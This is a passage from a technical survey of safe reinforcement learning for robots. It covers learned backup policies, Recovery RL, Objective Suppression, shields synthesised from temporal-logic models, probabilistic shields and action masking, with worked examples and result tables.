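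The backup policy may have to take over at any moment, so its training runs start with random joint positions, speeds and accelerations. It shares the task policy's action space, so its evasive movements also stay within the kinematic limits.

Kiemel and colleagues trained a separate backup policy for each of three simulated scenes. In the space scene, models of a space station and an asteroid circle the robot arm on fixed paths. In the ball scene, someone throws balls at the arm from random directions, throwing a new one after each miss. In the human scene, a person moves their hands to random points and ignores the robot.

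Training the backup policy raised the share of two-second runs without a collision from 38% to 91% in the space scene, from 48% to 91% in the ball scene and from 51% to 94% in the human scene. The share can't reach 100% because a collision is unavoidable from some of the random starting states. When the arm started in a state where it could avoid a collision for the first two seconds, the backup policy lasted more than 40,000 seconds in the space and human scenes, where the arm can retreat to a safe place. The ball scene has no safe place, and a ball hit the arm after 85 seconds on average.

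### Simulating the next N steps

To check a proposed action, the program simulates that action and then N steps of the backup policy, each a tenth of a second long. If the simulation contains a collision, the backup policy takes over, starting with an action from the previous step's collision-free simulation.

In the thesis on this work, Kiemel states three conditions that together rule out collisions. The simulation must predict the real movements correctly, the arm must start in a state from which the backup policy can keep it safe, and a task policy action must pass the check at least once every N + 1 steps. If no action passes for longer than that, the backup policy runs beyond the period covered by the last successful simulation.

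Kiemel and colleagues tested the simulation with random actions, which resemble those at the start of training. All runs began in states from which the backup policy could avoid a collision for at least three seconds. The table shows the average number of seconds until a collision. In the "predictable" versions, the simulation had advance information about where the next ball or hand movement would go.

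| Scene | N = 0 | N = 1 | N = 5 | N = 20 | N = 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Space | 2.7 | 6.8 | 170 | over 2,000 | over 2,000 |
| Ball | 3.6 | 10.4 | 64 | 160 | 116 |
| Ball, predictable | 3.8 | 10.9 | 69 | 165 | 182 |
| Human | 3.7 | 11.1 | 63 | 72 | 65 |
| Human, predictable | 3.7 | 11.3 | 701 | over 2,000 | over 2,000 |

Looking only one step ahead hardly helps, because by then the arm can no longer avoid the collision. The necessary horizon depends on the type of collision, since half a second is enough to stop before hitting a table, but avoiding a moving obstacle takes longer. With N = 0, more than half of the collisions in every scene were with the table or the arm itself. With N = 5, there were no such collisions in the predictable scenes, and almost all the remaining collisions in the other scenes were with moving obstacles.

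In the ball and human scenes, a longer simulation eventually stops helping because it covers only one possible future. Once the current ball has missed, the simulation generates the next one, and the real ball will almost certainly come from another direction. The program may then approve a movement into the path of the real ball, or refuse a harmless movement because the simulated ball would hit the arm. Between N = 20 and N = 30, the share of replaced actions in the ball scene rose from 7.1% to 8.4%, while the time until a collision fell from 160 to 116 seconds. The additional refusals didn't make the arm safer, perhaps because the arm gets hit every 85 seconds when the backup policy acts alone.

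The program could simulate many possible balls and count how many hit the arm, but even a single simulation was too slow. On a desktop processor with N = 5, it took 1.2 times as long as the movement in the space and ball scenes and twice as long in the human scene. With N = 20, the human scene took almost five times as long.

Kiemel and colleagues also tried the older braking backup in these scenes. The arm needed 2.9 steps on average to stop, and it collided after 14 seconds in the space scene, 21 in the ball scene and 32 in the human scene. All of these collisions were with moving obstacles. The learned backup policy with N = 5 lasted longer in all three scenes, including 12 times as long in the space scene and twice as long in the human scene. It also replaced fewer actions, for example 4.5% instead of 7.1% in the human scene. The program can allow more of the task policy's actions when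 the backup policy can escape from more situations.

### Risk networks

A neural network can learn in advance to predict the outcomes of these simulations. For each training example, Kiemel and colleagues put the simulated arm into a random state, carry out one random action and then run the backup policy for 20 steps. The label is 1 if a collision occurs and 0 otherwise. From many such examples, a network can learn the average outcome over all the balls that might come next, so it outputs a probability of collision instead of the yes or no that a single simulation gives. It runs in real time, taking 9% to 19% of the movement's duration.

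All types of collision get the same label, so the program has only one risk and one threshold, and it can't treat the person more carefully than the table. The same simulated runs could supply separate labels, which would allow separate thresholds.

Kiemel and colleagues compare four ways to use such a network. The state-action version uses the current state and the proposed action. A version that uses only the current state tends to trigger the backup policy too late, when the arm is already in danger. The other two calculate the arm's next state from the proposed action, but one keeps the obstacles at their current positions and the other predicts their movement. Predicting the movement gave the longest time until a collision for a given share of replaced actions, but it requires a forecast of where each obstacle will be a tenth of a second later.

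The networks also make mistakes. As in CoFreeVLA's training, Kiemel gives collision examples more weight, so the network misses fewer collisions but raises more false alarms.

### What a lower risk threshold costs

Lowering the threshold makes the backup policy act more often. Kiemel and colleagues trained policies for the reaching task at two thresholds per scene, chosen to give a certain intervention rate at the start of training. The table shows the results for the state-action network. The last column is the product of the two before it, roughly the number of targets the arm reaches per collision.

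| Scene and initial intervention rate | Targets per second | Seconds until a collision | Targets per collision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Space, 14% | 1.01 | 423 | 427 |
| Space, 16.5% | 0.93 | 428 | 398 |
| Ball, 15% | 0.70 | 69 | 48 |
| Ball, 30% | 0.52 | 89 | 46 |
| Human, 6.5% | 0.79 | 96 | 76 |
| Human, 7.5% | 0.49 | 191 | 94 |

In the ball scene, doubling the number of initial interventions reduced the number of targets reached by a quarter and increased the time until a collision by 29%. The arm was no safer per target reached. With these added interventions, it already avoided collisions for about as long as the backup policy does alone, so lowering the threshold further probably wouldn't have helped much.

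The lower threshold had a larger effect in the human scene, where the time until a collision doubled but the arm reached 38% fewer targets. This is surprising, since the initial intervention rates differed by only one percentage point. By the end of training, the rates had diverged to 10% and 16% because the trained arm no longer moved at random. Each row also depends on the particular policy that training produced, so small differences between rows mean little.

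In the space scene, improving the risk estimate helped more than lowering the threshold. The version that predicts the obstacles' movement lasted 887 seconds at the higher threshold and 1,647 seconds at the lower one, and the arm still reached 0.94 and 0.90 targets per second, respectively.

The same backup policies and risk networks also worked for a second task, in which the arm shoots balls into moving baskets. In the space and human scenes, the trained arm scored 1.84 and 1.19 baskets per second and went more than 20,000 seconds without a collision. In the ball scene, it scored 1.38 baskets per second and went 86 seconds without a collision. The human scene was much safer here than in the reaching task, perhaps because the arm didn't have to reach into the person's workspace.

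Kiemel and colleagues compared their method with one that corrects risky actions by solving a quadratic programme, using a simpler space scene without a table or self-collisions. With random actions, the arm lasted 855 seconds with the state-action network, which replaced 7% of the actions, and 36 seconds with the other method, which altered 12%. After training, it lasted 4,325 seconds and reached 0.82 targets per second with the state-action network, compared with 2,217 seconds and 0.70 targets per second with the other method. A real arm has carried out the reaching task for the space scene, with obstacles assumed to move as they did in training. This shows that the method runs in real time, but it doesn't test how well the arm avoids a real person.

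### Recovery RL: learning both policies together

Kiemel and colleagues finish training the backup policy before the task policy starts to learn. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, keep training both. They first train a cost critic and the backup policy, which they call the recovery policy, on recorded examples of violations. The robot then starts on its task, and the critic and both policies keep learning.

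The critic predicts the risk of the combined behaviour, in which the task policy acts when permitted and the recovery policy acts otherwise. The recovery policy learns to choose the actions with the lowest predicted risk. The combined behaviour changes with the task policy, so the critic and the recovery policy are specific to one task. In return, the method doesn't need a simulator and can learn from camera images.

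Replacing actions creates a problem for learning. Suppose the task policy proposes to move forward, but the recovery policy moves the robot back and the robot earns no reward. If this step is stored as "back, no reward", the task policy never learns that proposing "forward" in this state is useless. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore record the proposed action with the outcome of the action the robot took. The task policy then learns as if the environment had pushed the robot back from dangerous places. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed its task.

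Thananjeyan and colleagues compared methods by the number of successes per violation. Recovery RL did 2 to 20 times better than the next best method in six simulated settings. On a real surgical robot that had to reach a target without touching obstacles, it did three times better, although with only three runs per method. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already active when a violation occurred, as with the balancing cart. The researchers find this encouraging because the robot could call a human at that point. This would help only if the warning came early enough for the person to react.

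### A backup policy has to balance risks too

Switching removes the task reward from the backup policy's decisions, but safety requirements can still conflict. Zhou and colleagues found this when applying Recovery RL to a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", which had to reach a target without hitting obstacles or collapsing. The recovery policy minimised a weighted sum of the two risks. It ignored the obstacles when the weight on collapsing was high, and tended to collapse in front of them when that weight was low.

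An example with invented numbers shows why. The ant is walking towards an obstacle and can do one of three things:

| Action | Collision risk | Collapse risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop abruptly | 0 | 0.30 |
| Turn | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Keep walking | 0.50 | 0.02 |

With a threshold of 0.20 for each risk, only turning is acceptable. But the switching rule checks only the task policy's action and carries out the backup policy's action without a check. If the backup policy minimises the collision risk plus w times the collapse risk, it stops abruptly when w is below 0.75, turns when w is between 0.75 and about 4.4, and keeps walking when w is higher. Kiemel and colleagues' backup policy could have the same problem, since its reward is a weighted sum of three distances.

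### Objective Suppression

Zhou and colleagues start from a stricter problem than the usual CMDP, which they call a uniformly constrained Markov decision process. It limits the predicted future cost of every action that the policy takes with a probability above zero:

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q_i^\pi(s,a) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } i \text{ and every visited } (s,a)$$

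The car in the earlier example, which drove fast 40% of the time at twice the collision limit, would break this constraint.

A Lagrangian method would now need a multiplier for every requirement in every state and for every action. To avoid this, Zhou and colleagues derive a formula for the weights. Take an action in a recorded run. If no violation follows, training should judge the action by its future reward Q_r. If violation i follows, training should judge it by −w_i Q_i, where w_i is a fixed weight. Switching abruptly between these two judgements makes the gradient noisy, so they average over all runs that contain this action in this state. The action's score becomes

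$$p_0\,Q_r - \sum_i w_i\,p_i\,Q_i$$

where p₀ is the probability that no violation follows and p_i the probability that violation i does. Neither is easy to calculate when a run continues after a violation. As a substitute for p_i, they use the critic's value Q_i. For p₀, they need a number that is near 1 when all risks are low and falls towards 0 when any of them is high, and they choose exp(−κ Σ Q_j). The score is then

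$$e^{-\kappa \sum_j Q_j}\,Q_r - \sum_i w_i\,Q_i^2 \;=\; e^{-\kappa \sum_j Q_j}\Big[\,Q_r - \sum_i \lambda_i\,Q_i\Big], \qquad \lambda_i = w_i\,Q_i\,e^{\kappa \sum_j Q_j}$$

The bracket has the form of a Lagrangian with a separate multiplier λ_i for every state and action. If κ is 3 and both weights are 1, risks of 0.01 and 0.02 reduce the reward to 91% of its normal strength. Risks of 0.1 and 0.4 reduce it to 22%, and the multipliers are then 0.45 and 1.79. Unlike an ordinary multiplier, λ_i doesn't keep growing until the limit ε is met. The formula doesn't include ε, so this method doesn't guarantee that the policy will stay within the limit.

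Zhou and colleagues add the method to Recovery RL and use the formula to train both policies. The method may help the recovery policy because it squares the risks. Squaring makes the larger risk dominate, so a poorly chosen weight does less harm. In the example of the ant in front of an obstacle, an ant that minimises the collision risk squared plus w times the collapse risk squared turns for any w between about 0.3 and 24.

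The table shows the averages for the ant over five training runs.

| Method | Reward | Collisions | Collapses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed penalties | 1,134 | 69.70 | 0.39 |
| Recovery RL | 1,280 | 6.47 | 0.42 |
| With Objective Suppression, κ = 3 | 1,215 | 4.36 | 0.43 |
| With Objective Suppression, κ = 1 | 1,176 | 2.93 | 0.54 |

With κ = 3, the ant had a third fewer collisions and earned 5% less reward. With κ = 1, it had even fewer collisions but collapsed more often, although the collapse figures varied about as much between training runs as between the two settings. A larger κ suppresses the reward more strongly, so κ = 3 should give the more cautious policy, but it gave more reward and more collisions than κ = 1. Zhou and colleagues don't explain this.

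They also tested the method on SafeBench, a set of simulated driving scenarios where the car should avoid collisions and stay in its lane. Compared with Recovery RL, collisions fell from 0.24 to 0.078 and the lane-departure cost from 33 to 13. The reward, which measures progress along the route, fell by a third, from 125 to 83, though they call this decrease small. A car that covers less ground has fewer chances to hit something, but even relative to the reward, collisions fell by half and the lane-departure cost by about 40%.

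The comparison is probably too favourable to Objective Suppression. Zhou and colleagues left out Recovery RL's preliminary training on recorded violations, and Thananjeyan and colleagues had found that Recovery RL performs much worse without this training.

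## Shields computed from a model of the environment

Kiemel and colleagues approve an action if one particular backup policy can keep the arm safe afterwards. Given a model of the environment with finitely many states, a program can instead consider every policy before the robot starts. The result is a shield, which in its simplest form is a table of the actions permitted in each state. *Shield Synthesis* (2015) introduced the method for electronic controllers, with traffic lights as an example, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) applied it to policies that learn.

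A pre-shield removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses, so it works as an action mask. A post-shield lets the policy choose first, then replaces any forbidden action with a permitted one. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) points out that both need the same table.

### From a requirement to an automaton

The designer first writes each requirement as a formula in linear temporal logic, which describes how events may follow each other. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic, such as **G** ("always") and **W** ("until, or forever if that never happens"). Two examples are

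$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{collision} \qquad\qquad \mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{sign} \rightarrow (\text{slow}\;\mathbf{W}\;\text{end})\big)$$

The second formula requires a car that passes a speed-limit sign to drive slowly until it passes the sign that ends the limit. Both formulas are safety properties, meaning that every violation is visible after finitely many steps. "The car eventually arrives" is not a safety property, because a car that hasn't arrived yet may still arrive later.

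A program then converts the formula into an automaton, a small machine that tracks the requirement as events occur. The automaton for the speed limit has three states: "free", "limited" and "violated". It moves to "limited" at a speed limit sign, back to "free" at an end sign, and to "violated" if the car drives fast while the limit applies.

The next step combines the automaton with the model of the environment. Each state of this product pairs a state of the environment with a state of the automaton, such as "on the bridge, limited". The automaton's state is needed because the car's position alone doesn't show whether it has passed a sign.

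### Finding the states where safety can last

The program treats the product as a game. The robot picks an action, and the environment picks any outcome that the model allows. The program looks for the states from which the robot can keep the property forever, whatever the environment does. It starts with the set W₀ of all states without a violation and repeatedly removes those that offer no safe way to continue:

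$$W_{k+1} = \big\{\, x \in W_k \;:\; \text{some action } a \text{ has } \mathrm{Post}(x,a) \subseteq W_k \,\big\}$$

Post(x, a) is the set of states that may follow action a in state x. The sets being computed can only shrink from one round to the next, so with finitely many states the computation reaches a fixed point, where another round changes nothing.

Suppose a warehouse robot must never collide with a person and never fall down the stairs. The model of its environment has six states: dock, hall, corridor, fork, collision and fall. After a collision or a fall, the robot stays in that state.

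| State | Action | Possible next states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dock | short cut | corridor |
| Dock | long way | hall |
| Hall | fast | dock, or corridor if the robot slides |
| Hall | slow | dock |
| Corridor | forward | fork |
| Fork | left | fall |
| Fork | right | collision |

W₀ contains the dock, hall, corridor and fork. The first round removes the fork, since both of its actions lead to a violation. The second removes the corridor, because its only action leads to the fork. The third removes nothing, so the computation stops, leaving the dock and the hall. The shield permits only the long way at the dock and only slow driving in the hall.

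Every remaining state has at least one permitted action that leads only to remaining states, so recursive feasibility holds by construction. The remaining set is also as large as possible, so the resulting shield is what *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) calls the most permissive shield. This shield refuses an action only if no policy could guarantee safety afterwards.

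### Why two correct shields can fail together

It would be convenient to compute one shield per requirement and permit only the actions that all of them permit. In the warehouse, this fails:

| State | Shield against collisions | Shield against falls | Permitted by both | Shield for the conjunction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dock | short cut, long way | short cut, long way | short cut, long way | long way |
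| Hall | fast, slow | fast, slow | fast, slow | slow |
| Corridor | forward | forward | forward | never reached |
| Fork | left | right | none | never reached |

Each shield is correct for its own requirement. At the fork, the robot can avoid a collision by going left and a fall by going right, so both shields classify the fork as safe. If the robot is restricted to actions that both shields permit, it can still take the short cut, but it then has no permitted action at the fork. The two critics for the trapped car failed in the same way, because each critic's estimates relied on an evasive action that the other ruled out.

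The program must therefore compute the shield for the conjunction of the properties. This computation removes the fork, then every action that might lead to it. Separate shields can still save work as a first filter, since the shield for the conjunction never permits an action that one of them blocks. But the program must then run the fixed-point computation again on the remaining actions.

The conjunction is expensive because automaton sizes multiply. With a model of |S| states and automata of sizes |Q₁| to |Q_K|, the product has up to

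$$|S| \times |Q_1| \times \dots \times |Q_K|$$

states. All violations can share a single error state, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* uses such merging to obtain a game with 602 states in one example. The other combinations remain. Ten requirements whose automata each have three states without a violation turn a model of 1,000 states into one of 59 million. The growth comes from requirements that need memory, like the speed limit. "Never collide" adds no states apart from the error state, so a robot with many simple prohibitions can afford more of them.

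### Limits on probability

The warehouse shield would refuse to let the robot drive fast in the hall even if it slid only once in a million trips. A probabilistic shield accepts some risk. It first computes the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from each state, V_min, and then the risk of each action:

$$\rho(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{\min}(s')$$

The shield blocks an action whose risk exceeds a limit, but the limit applies to each decision and doesn't bound the risk over the whole run. Suppose the robot slides into the corridor on 5% of its fast trips and otherwise returns to the dock, where it could stay safe forever. Driving fast has a risk of 0.05, so a shield with a limit of 0.05 permits it every time. After 20 fast trips, the chance of an accident is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The risk of 0.05 is correct only if the robot behaves as safely as possible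 after the trip, but here it drove fast again.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that when the probability of an accident is limited over a whole run, no shield can always both guarantee the limit and permit every policy that meets it. Their counterexample can be restated with a robot that finds the floor either wet or crowded, with equal probability. In both cases, it can go slowly, which is safe, or hurry, which always ends in an accident. If the probability of an accident may be at most 0.5, a policy that hurries only on the wet floor meets the limit, and so does one that hurries only in the crowd. When the robot proposes to hurry on the wet floor, whether the shield should allow it depends on what the robot would have done in the crowd, and the shield has no information about that.

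The same example shows why combining safe probabilistic shields can be unsafe. One shield permits hurrying only on the wet floor and another only in the crowd, and each keeps the probability of an accident at or below 0.5. Their union, which permits any action that either shield permits, allows the robot to hurry in both cases, and an accident is then certain. Both of these shields enforce the same property. For shields that limit the risk of violating different properties, a designer would take the intersection, which permits only actions that both shields permit. This keeps both limits as long as such an action exists, but there may be none, as at the fork.

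Heck and colleagues build a safe shield by starting with one that permits only the safest actions, then going through a list of choices that the policy made in earlier runs. They add a choice only if the worst policy that the enlarged shield permits still meets the limit. The order of the list matters because, in the example, permitting whichever kind of hurrying comes first rules out the other. The program can also collect these choices while the robot is operating, but it must wait until a run ends to update the shield. If it updated during a run, it would permit hurrying on whichever floor the robot found.

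The table shows results for policies that maximise reward and ignore safety. Each entry gives the probability of a violation and the share of the policy's choices that the shield permits.

| Model and limit | No shield | Classical shield | Per-step limit | Built from recorded choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drone delivery, 0.05 | 0.240 | 0 / 21% | 0.001 / 21% | 0.050 / 26% |
| Drone delivery, 0.20 | 0.240 | 0 / 21% | 0.240 / 100% | 0.200 / 66% |
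| Larger drone model, 0.20 | 0.912 | 0 / 16% | 0.139 / 92% | 0.200 / 74% |
| Power management, 0.01 | 0.479 | 0 / 77% | 0.479 / 100% | 0.010 / 79% |

The per-step shield often behaved either like the classical shield or as if there were no shield. In the power management task, the probability of a violation was 48 times the limit. It did better on the larger drone model, permitting more choices with fewer violations, but nothing guaranteed this. Even the slowest of the new shields handled about 700 decisions per second. All of them need a model with exact probabilities.

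### When the probabilities are uncertain

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the probabilities from samples. Their shield also avoids the dilemma of the wet and crowded floors by making the policy divide a violation budget among the possible next states. The budget starts at the limit for the whole run, and the policy must divide it with each action, before the next state is known. In the example, the policy can assign a budget of 1 to the wet floor and 0 to the crowd, an average of 0.5, and may then hurry only on the wet floor.

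The samples give an interval for each transition probability, and the shield checks the budget against the worst values in these intervals:

$$\max_{P \,\in\, \text{intervals}} \;\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s') \;\le\; y$$

Here y is the current budget and v(s′) is the budget assigned to state s′. The assigned budget must be at least the lowest risk the robot can guarantee from s′. Suppose y is 0.10 and the estimated probability of a wet floor is 0.3, with an interval from 0.2 to 0.4. Budgets of 0.24 for the wet floor and 0.04 for the crowd average 0.10 under the estimate but 0.12 in the worst case, so the shield rejects them. It would accept budgets of 0.19 and 0.04, which average 0.10 in the worst case.

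Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested this on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and a Pacman game, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for every state and action. Shields that relied on the estimates alone often missed the required safety level when samples were scarce. The robust shields met it every time but earned lower reward, and their performance came close to that of a shield with the true probabilities as the number of samples increased. In a slippery version of Pacman, the intervals from the fewest samples were so wide that no shield could meet the limit. Each safety measurement used only 15 runs, so the assurance of safety comes mainly from the proof.

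Samples alone can't prove that a transition is impossible. After 100 trials without a slide, the 95% interval for the probability of a slide still extends to 3.6%. The method therefore requires either a list of the transitions that can occur or a positive lower bound on their probabilities.

### Splitting the model when the robot can't see everything

A robot with poor sensors can only narrow its current state down to a set of possible states. A shield must then permit only actions that are safe in every state in the set. The number of such sets grows exponentially with the number of states, and a maze with 37 states has 137 billion.

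In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) divide the model into parts, such as the four quadrants of a map. They compute a shield for each part and permit an action only if all the shields permit it. For a maze with 257 states, computing the shields this way took 25 minutes, compared with 105 minutes for the whole model. For a task with 49,235 states, in which the robot has to intercept another robot, it took 77 minutes, while the computation for the whole model hadn't finished after 28 hours.

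They say their method can handle environments two orders of magnitude larger than the ordinary method can. Among the models whose sizes they report, however, the largest their method could handle was only about five times as large as the largest the ordinary method could handle. They also computed a shield for one model whose states they could not count because it was too large.

Policies without a shield averaged 3,153 violations during learning, while policies with either combined shields or a single shield for the whole model had none. During learning, 75% of runs succeeded with the combined shields and 90% with the single shield. After learning, both reached 95%.

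This method intersects the sets of actions that are safe in each state the robot might be in, so the problem of the fork can return. If the robot might be in either of two quadrants, and only left is safe in one and only right in the other, no action remains. Carr and colleagues prove that no permitted sequence of actions enters a forbidden state, but this is trivially true when no actions are permitted, so the proof doesn't show that the robot always has a permitted action.

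### Contracts between several robots

Separate masks also cause problems when several robots share a space. Suppose two robots meet at a narrow bridge. Each can wait or cross, and the only unsafe outcome is both crossing at once. If each robot's mask must guarantee safety whatever the other robot does, both robots wait forever.

Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give each robot an obligation in temporal logic, and together the obligations must imply the safety property for the whole team. For example, if one robot has to wait, the other's mask can permit crossing. The program combines the model with one automaton per obligation. It then looks for the largest set of states in which every robot has at least one permitted action and every combination of permitted actions keeps the team in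 the set. It checks all the obligations at once, so they may depend on each other circularly. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* instead puts the robots in order and lets each rely only on those before it.

A safe contract can still be a poor one, for example if it makes the robot with the urgent delivery wait. Adalat and colleagues therefore prepare a library of contracts that have passed the check, and the learning program tries them and favours those with higher rewards. It switches contracts only between runs. In the largest environments, the search covered up to 12,001 contracts, and up to 390 passed.

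In three of the six test environments, independent masks could not enforce the chosen property. One was a warehouse where an unloaded robot must not block one that carries a requested shelf. No single move by the unloaded robot was safe against every move by the other, so its mask could rule out every move. Where independent masks did work, contracts produced more reward, close to that of a shielded central controller. The published curves show only reward, and the safety claim relies on the proof.

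### Tools for building shields

Until recently, a researcher who wanted a shield had to write a formal model and then connect a separate program's output to the learning code by hand. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library that makes this connection. The user supplies the model, the property, a risk limit for each action and a function that converts observations into states of the model. If no action in a state meets the limit, the library permits the least risky ones.

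A companion library, MiniGridSafe, also generates the model, but only for its own grid worlds. In one, the agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava. With limits of 0.01 and 0.001, the shielded agent had few accidents and earned high rewards early in training, while an agent without a shield kept having accidents. In another, an opponent patrols the grid, and the shield assumes that the opponent may make any possible move. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach its goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid the opponent.

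### A guarantee about the model

The main objection to shields is that they guarantee safety only in the model. If the floor is dry in the model but slippery in reality, the proof doesn't apply. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* builds this limit into the game, which the robot wins as soon as the environment does something the model rules out.

The abstraction also introduces errors. Suppose a model divides the distance to an obstacle into five-metre intervals, and a car needs 10 metres to stop. When the distance is between 10 and 15 metres, a sound shield must treat it as 10 and brake at once, up to five metres too early. If the designer uses the midpoint of 12.5 metres instead, the shield may brake too late to avoid the obstacle.

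One reply is that the model needs to cover only what matters for safety. Pranger and Könighofer model only the features relevant to safety and can replace uncertain probabilities with an opponent that always picks the worst outcome. Carr and colleagues don't need probabilities, only a model that includes every transition that can occur. They acknowledge that the robot may violate the required property if a transition is missing. Such a model is easier to build than an exact one, but each extra transition makes the shield more conservative.

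The model can also come from data, as in the robust shields. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) learns an approximate model while the policy trains, so shielding doesn't require one prepared in advance. Such a shield can hardly block a danger that hasn't yet appeared in the data.

None of these replies solves the problem of model size. TempestPy lists every state individually, which Pranger and Könighofer say restricts it to small models. The larger drone model of Heck and colleagues has 87,000 states, and the coarse model of a seven-joint arm has 10¹⁴. For now, shields are better suited to choosing an aisle or a lane than to controlling each joint's acceleration.

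## Masking and correcting unsafe actions

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) divides the ways of restricting a policy to actions known to be safe in the current state into masking, projection and replacement. Masking removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses, as a pre-shield does. Projection and replacement act after the policy has chosen an unsafe action. Projection changes it to the nearest safe action, while replacement substitutes an action that need not resemble the original. The substitute may be a random safe action or the action of a backup policy.

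Suppose a car can accelerate at anything from −7 to 3 m/s², but only values from −3 to −1 are safe right now, because the car ahead is slow and the one behind is close.

| Policy's output | Masking | Projection | Random replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | −1.2 | −1 | anything from −3 to −1 |
| 0 | −1.6 | −1 | anything from −3 to −1 |
| −2.5 | −2.1 | −2.5 | −2.5 |

The mask in this example scales the full range linearly into the permitted one, much as Kiemel and Kröger's action space does for each joint. It changes even outputs that were already safe, but different outputs still lead to different accelerations. Projection turns every output above −1 into −1, so the car uses that value far more often than any other. Random replacement spreads the forbidden outputs evenly over the permitted range, which helps exploration but makes it harder to repeat a good action.

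### Masks for a list of actions

If the policy chooses from a list, each requirement i can have its own mask m_i(s, a), which is 1 if the requirement permits action a in state s and 0 if it doesn't. The product of the masks is 1 only for actions that every requirement permits. The program multiplies the policy's probabilities by this product and rescales them so that they add up to 1 again:

$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\,\prod_i m_i(s,a)}{\sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\,\prod_i m_i(s,b)}$$

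Suppose a car keeps its lane with probability 0.5, changes to the left lane with probability 0.3 and changes to the right lane with probability 0.2. If the collision mask rules out keeping the lane, the other two probabilities become 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If another mask also rules out the right lane, the car moves left with probability 1. As with the warehouse shields, masks that are each correct can together rule out every action, so it is safer to compute one mask for all the requirements.

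The rescaling also affects learning. A policy gradient method makes an action more likely in proportion to its advantage over the policy's average action. The network gives each action b a score z_b, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. With the mask, the gradient for a chosen action a is

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi_m(a \mid s)}{\partial z_b} = \begin{cases} 1 - \pi_m(b \mid s) & \text{if } b = a \\ -\pi_m(b \mid s) & \text{if } b \ne a \text{ is permitted} \\ 0 & \text{if the mask removes } b \end{cases}$$

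If the car moves left and this goes well, the update raises the score for left and lowers the score for right, each in proportion to 0.4. The score for keeping the lane stays the same. If left and right do equally well, the updates cancel out on average. But if the designer forgets the rescaling and uses the original probabilities in the gradient, the average update is +0.3 for left, +0.2 for right and −0.5 for keeping the lane. The network uses the same parameters in every state, so the car may also become less likely to keep its lane where that is safe.

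Even with the correct gradient, the policy doesn't learn that the masked action is dangerous. Without the mask, it would still keep its lane half the time in this state.

Methods that learn action values need a similar correction. The target for the current action must include the value of the best *permitted* next action. Otherwise a state can look valuable because of an action the mask forbids.

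*Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) cites tests on real-time strategy games in which masking invalid actions made training more efficient than penalizing them, and scaled better as the number of actions grew.

### Why one interval per dimension is not enough

For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues apply the linear squeeze from the car example to each dimension separately. This method requires the permitted set to be a box with the same centre as the action space. It works badly when a constraint links several dimensions, such as a torque limit that links the shoulder and the elbow.

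A flying robot might have two rotors, each with a thrust between 0 and 10. The sum of the thrusts lifts it and their difference turns it. If the difference may be at most 1, the permitted thrusts form a diagonal band that covers 19% of the action space. The largest box inside this band is only 1 wide and 1 high, for example from 4.5 to 5.5 for each rotor. Within that box, the total thrust can vary only between 9 and 11, although any total from 0 to 20 is safe if both rotors change together.

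Stolz and colleagues encountered this problem with a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. When they required the permitted set to be a box, their program often couldn't find one. Krasowski and colleagues had used a box for a similar quadrotor, whose policy chose the total thrust and the rotation as separate actions. Redefining the actions can therefore remove a coupling, but several constraints may each couple the actions differently.

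### Three masks for convex sets

The masks of Stolz and colleagues require the permitted set to be convex, but it doesn't have to be a box. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points, as the diagonal band does.

**The ray mask** pulls each action towards the centre c of the permitted set. It measures the distance from c, in the direction of the proposed action a, to the edge of the permitted set (λ_perm) and to the edge of the whole action space (λ_all), and scales the action by their ratio:

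$$a' = c + \frac{\lambda_{\text{perm}}(a)}{\lambda_{\text{all}}(a)}\,(a - c)$$

In the rotor example, the centre is (5, 5). In the direction of the proposed action (8, 5), the permitted set ends 1 unit from the centre and the action space ends 5 units from it. The scaling therefore shrinks the deviation from 3 to 0.6, and the robot carries out (5.6, 5). The method needs the centre and a way to find the edge in any direction. The policy gradient stays the same as without the mask, because the scaling doesn't depend on the policy's parameters.

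**The generator mask** requires the permitted set to be a zonotope, a shape made by adding up line segments, or generators, around a centre. The policy outputs one number β between −1 and 1 per generator, and the action is

$$a' = c + G\beta$$

where the columns of G are the generators. With the generators (4.5, 4.5) and (0.5, −0.5), the first number sets the common thrust and the second sets the difference. An output of (0.5, −1) gives thrusts of 6.75 and 7.75. This zonotope covers 18 of the band's 19 units of area, whereas the box covers only 1.

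The number of generators has to be the same in every state because it fixes the size of the network's output. If there are more generators than action dimensions, several outputs can lead to the same action, and the policy gradient needs a different formula. Stolz and colleagues derive it for policies that draw their outputs from a normal distribution.

**The distributional mask** is the continuous version of the mask for a list of actions. It sets the probability density to zero outside the permitted set and rescales the rest:

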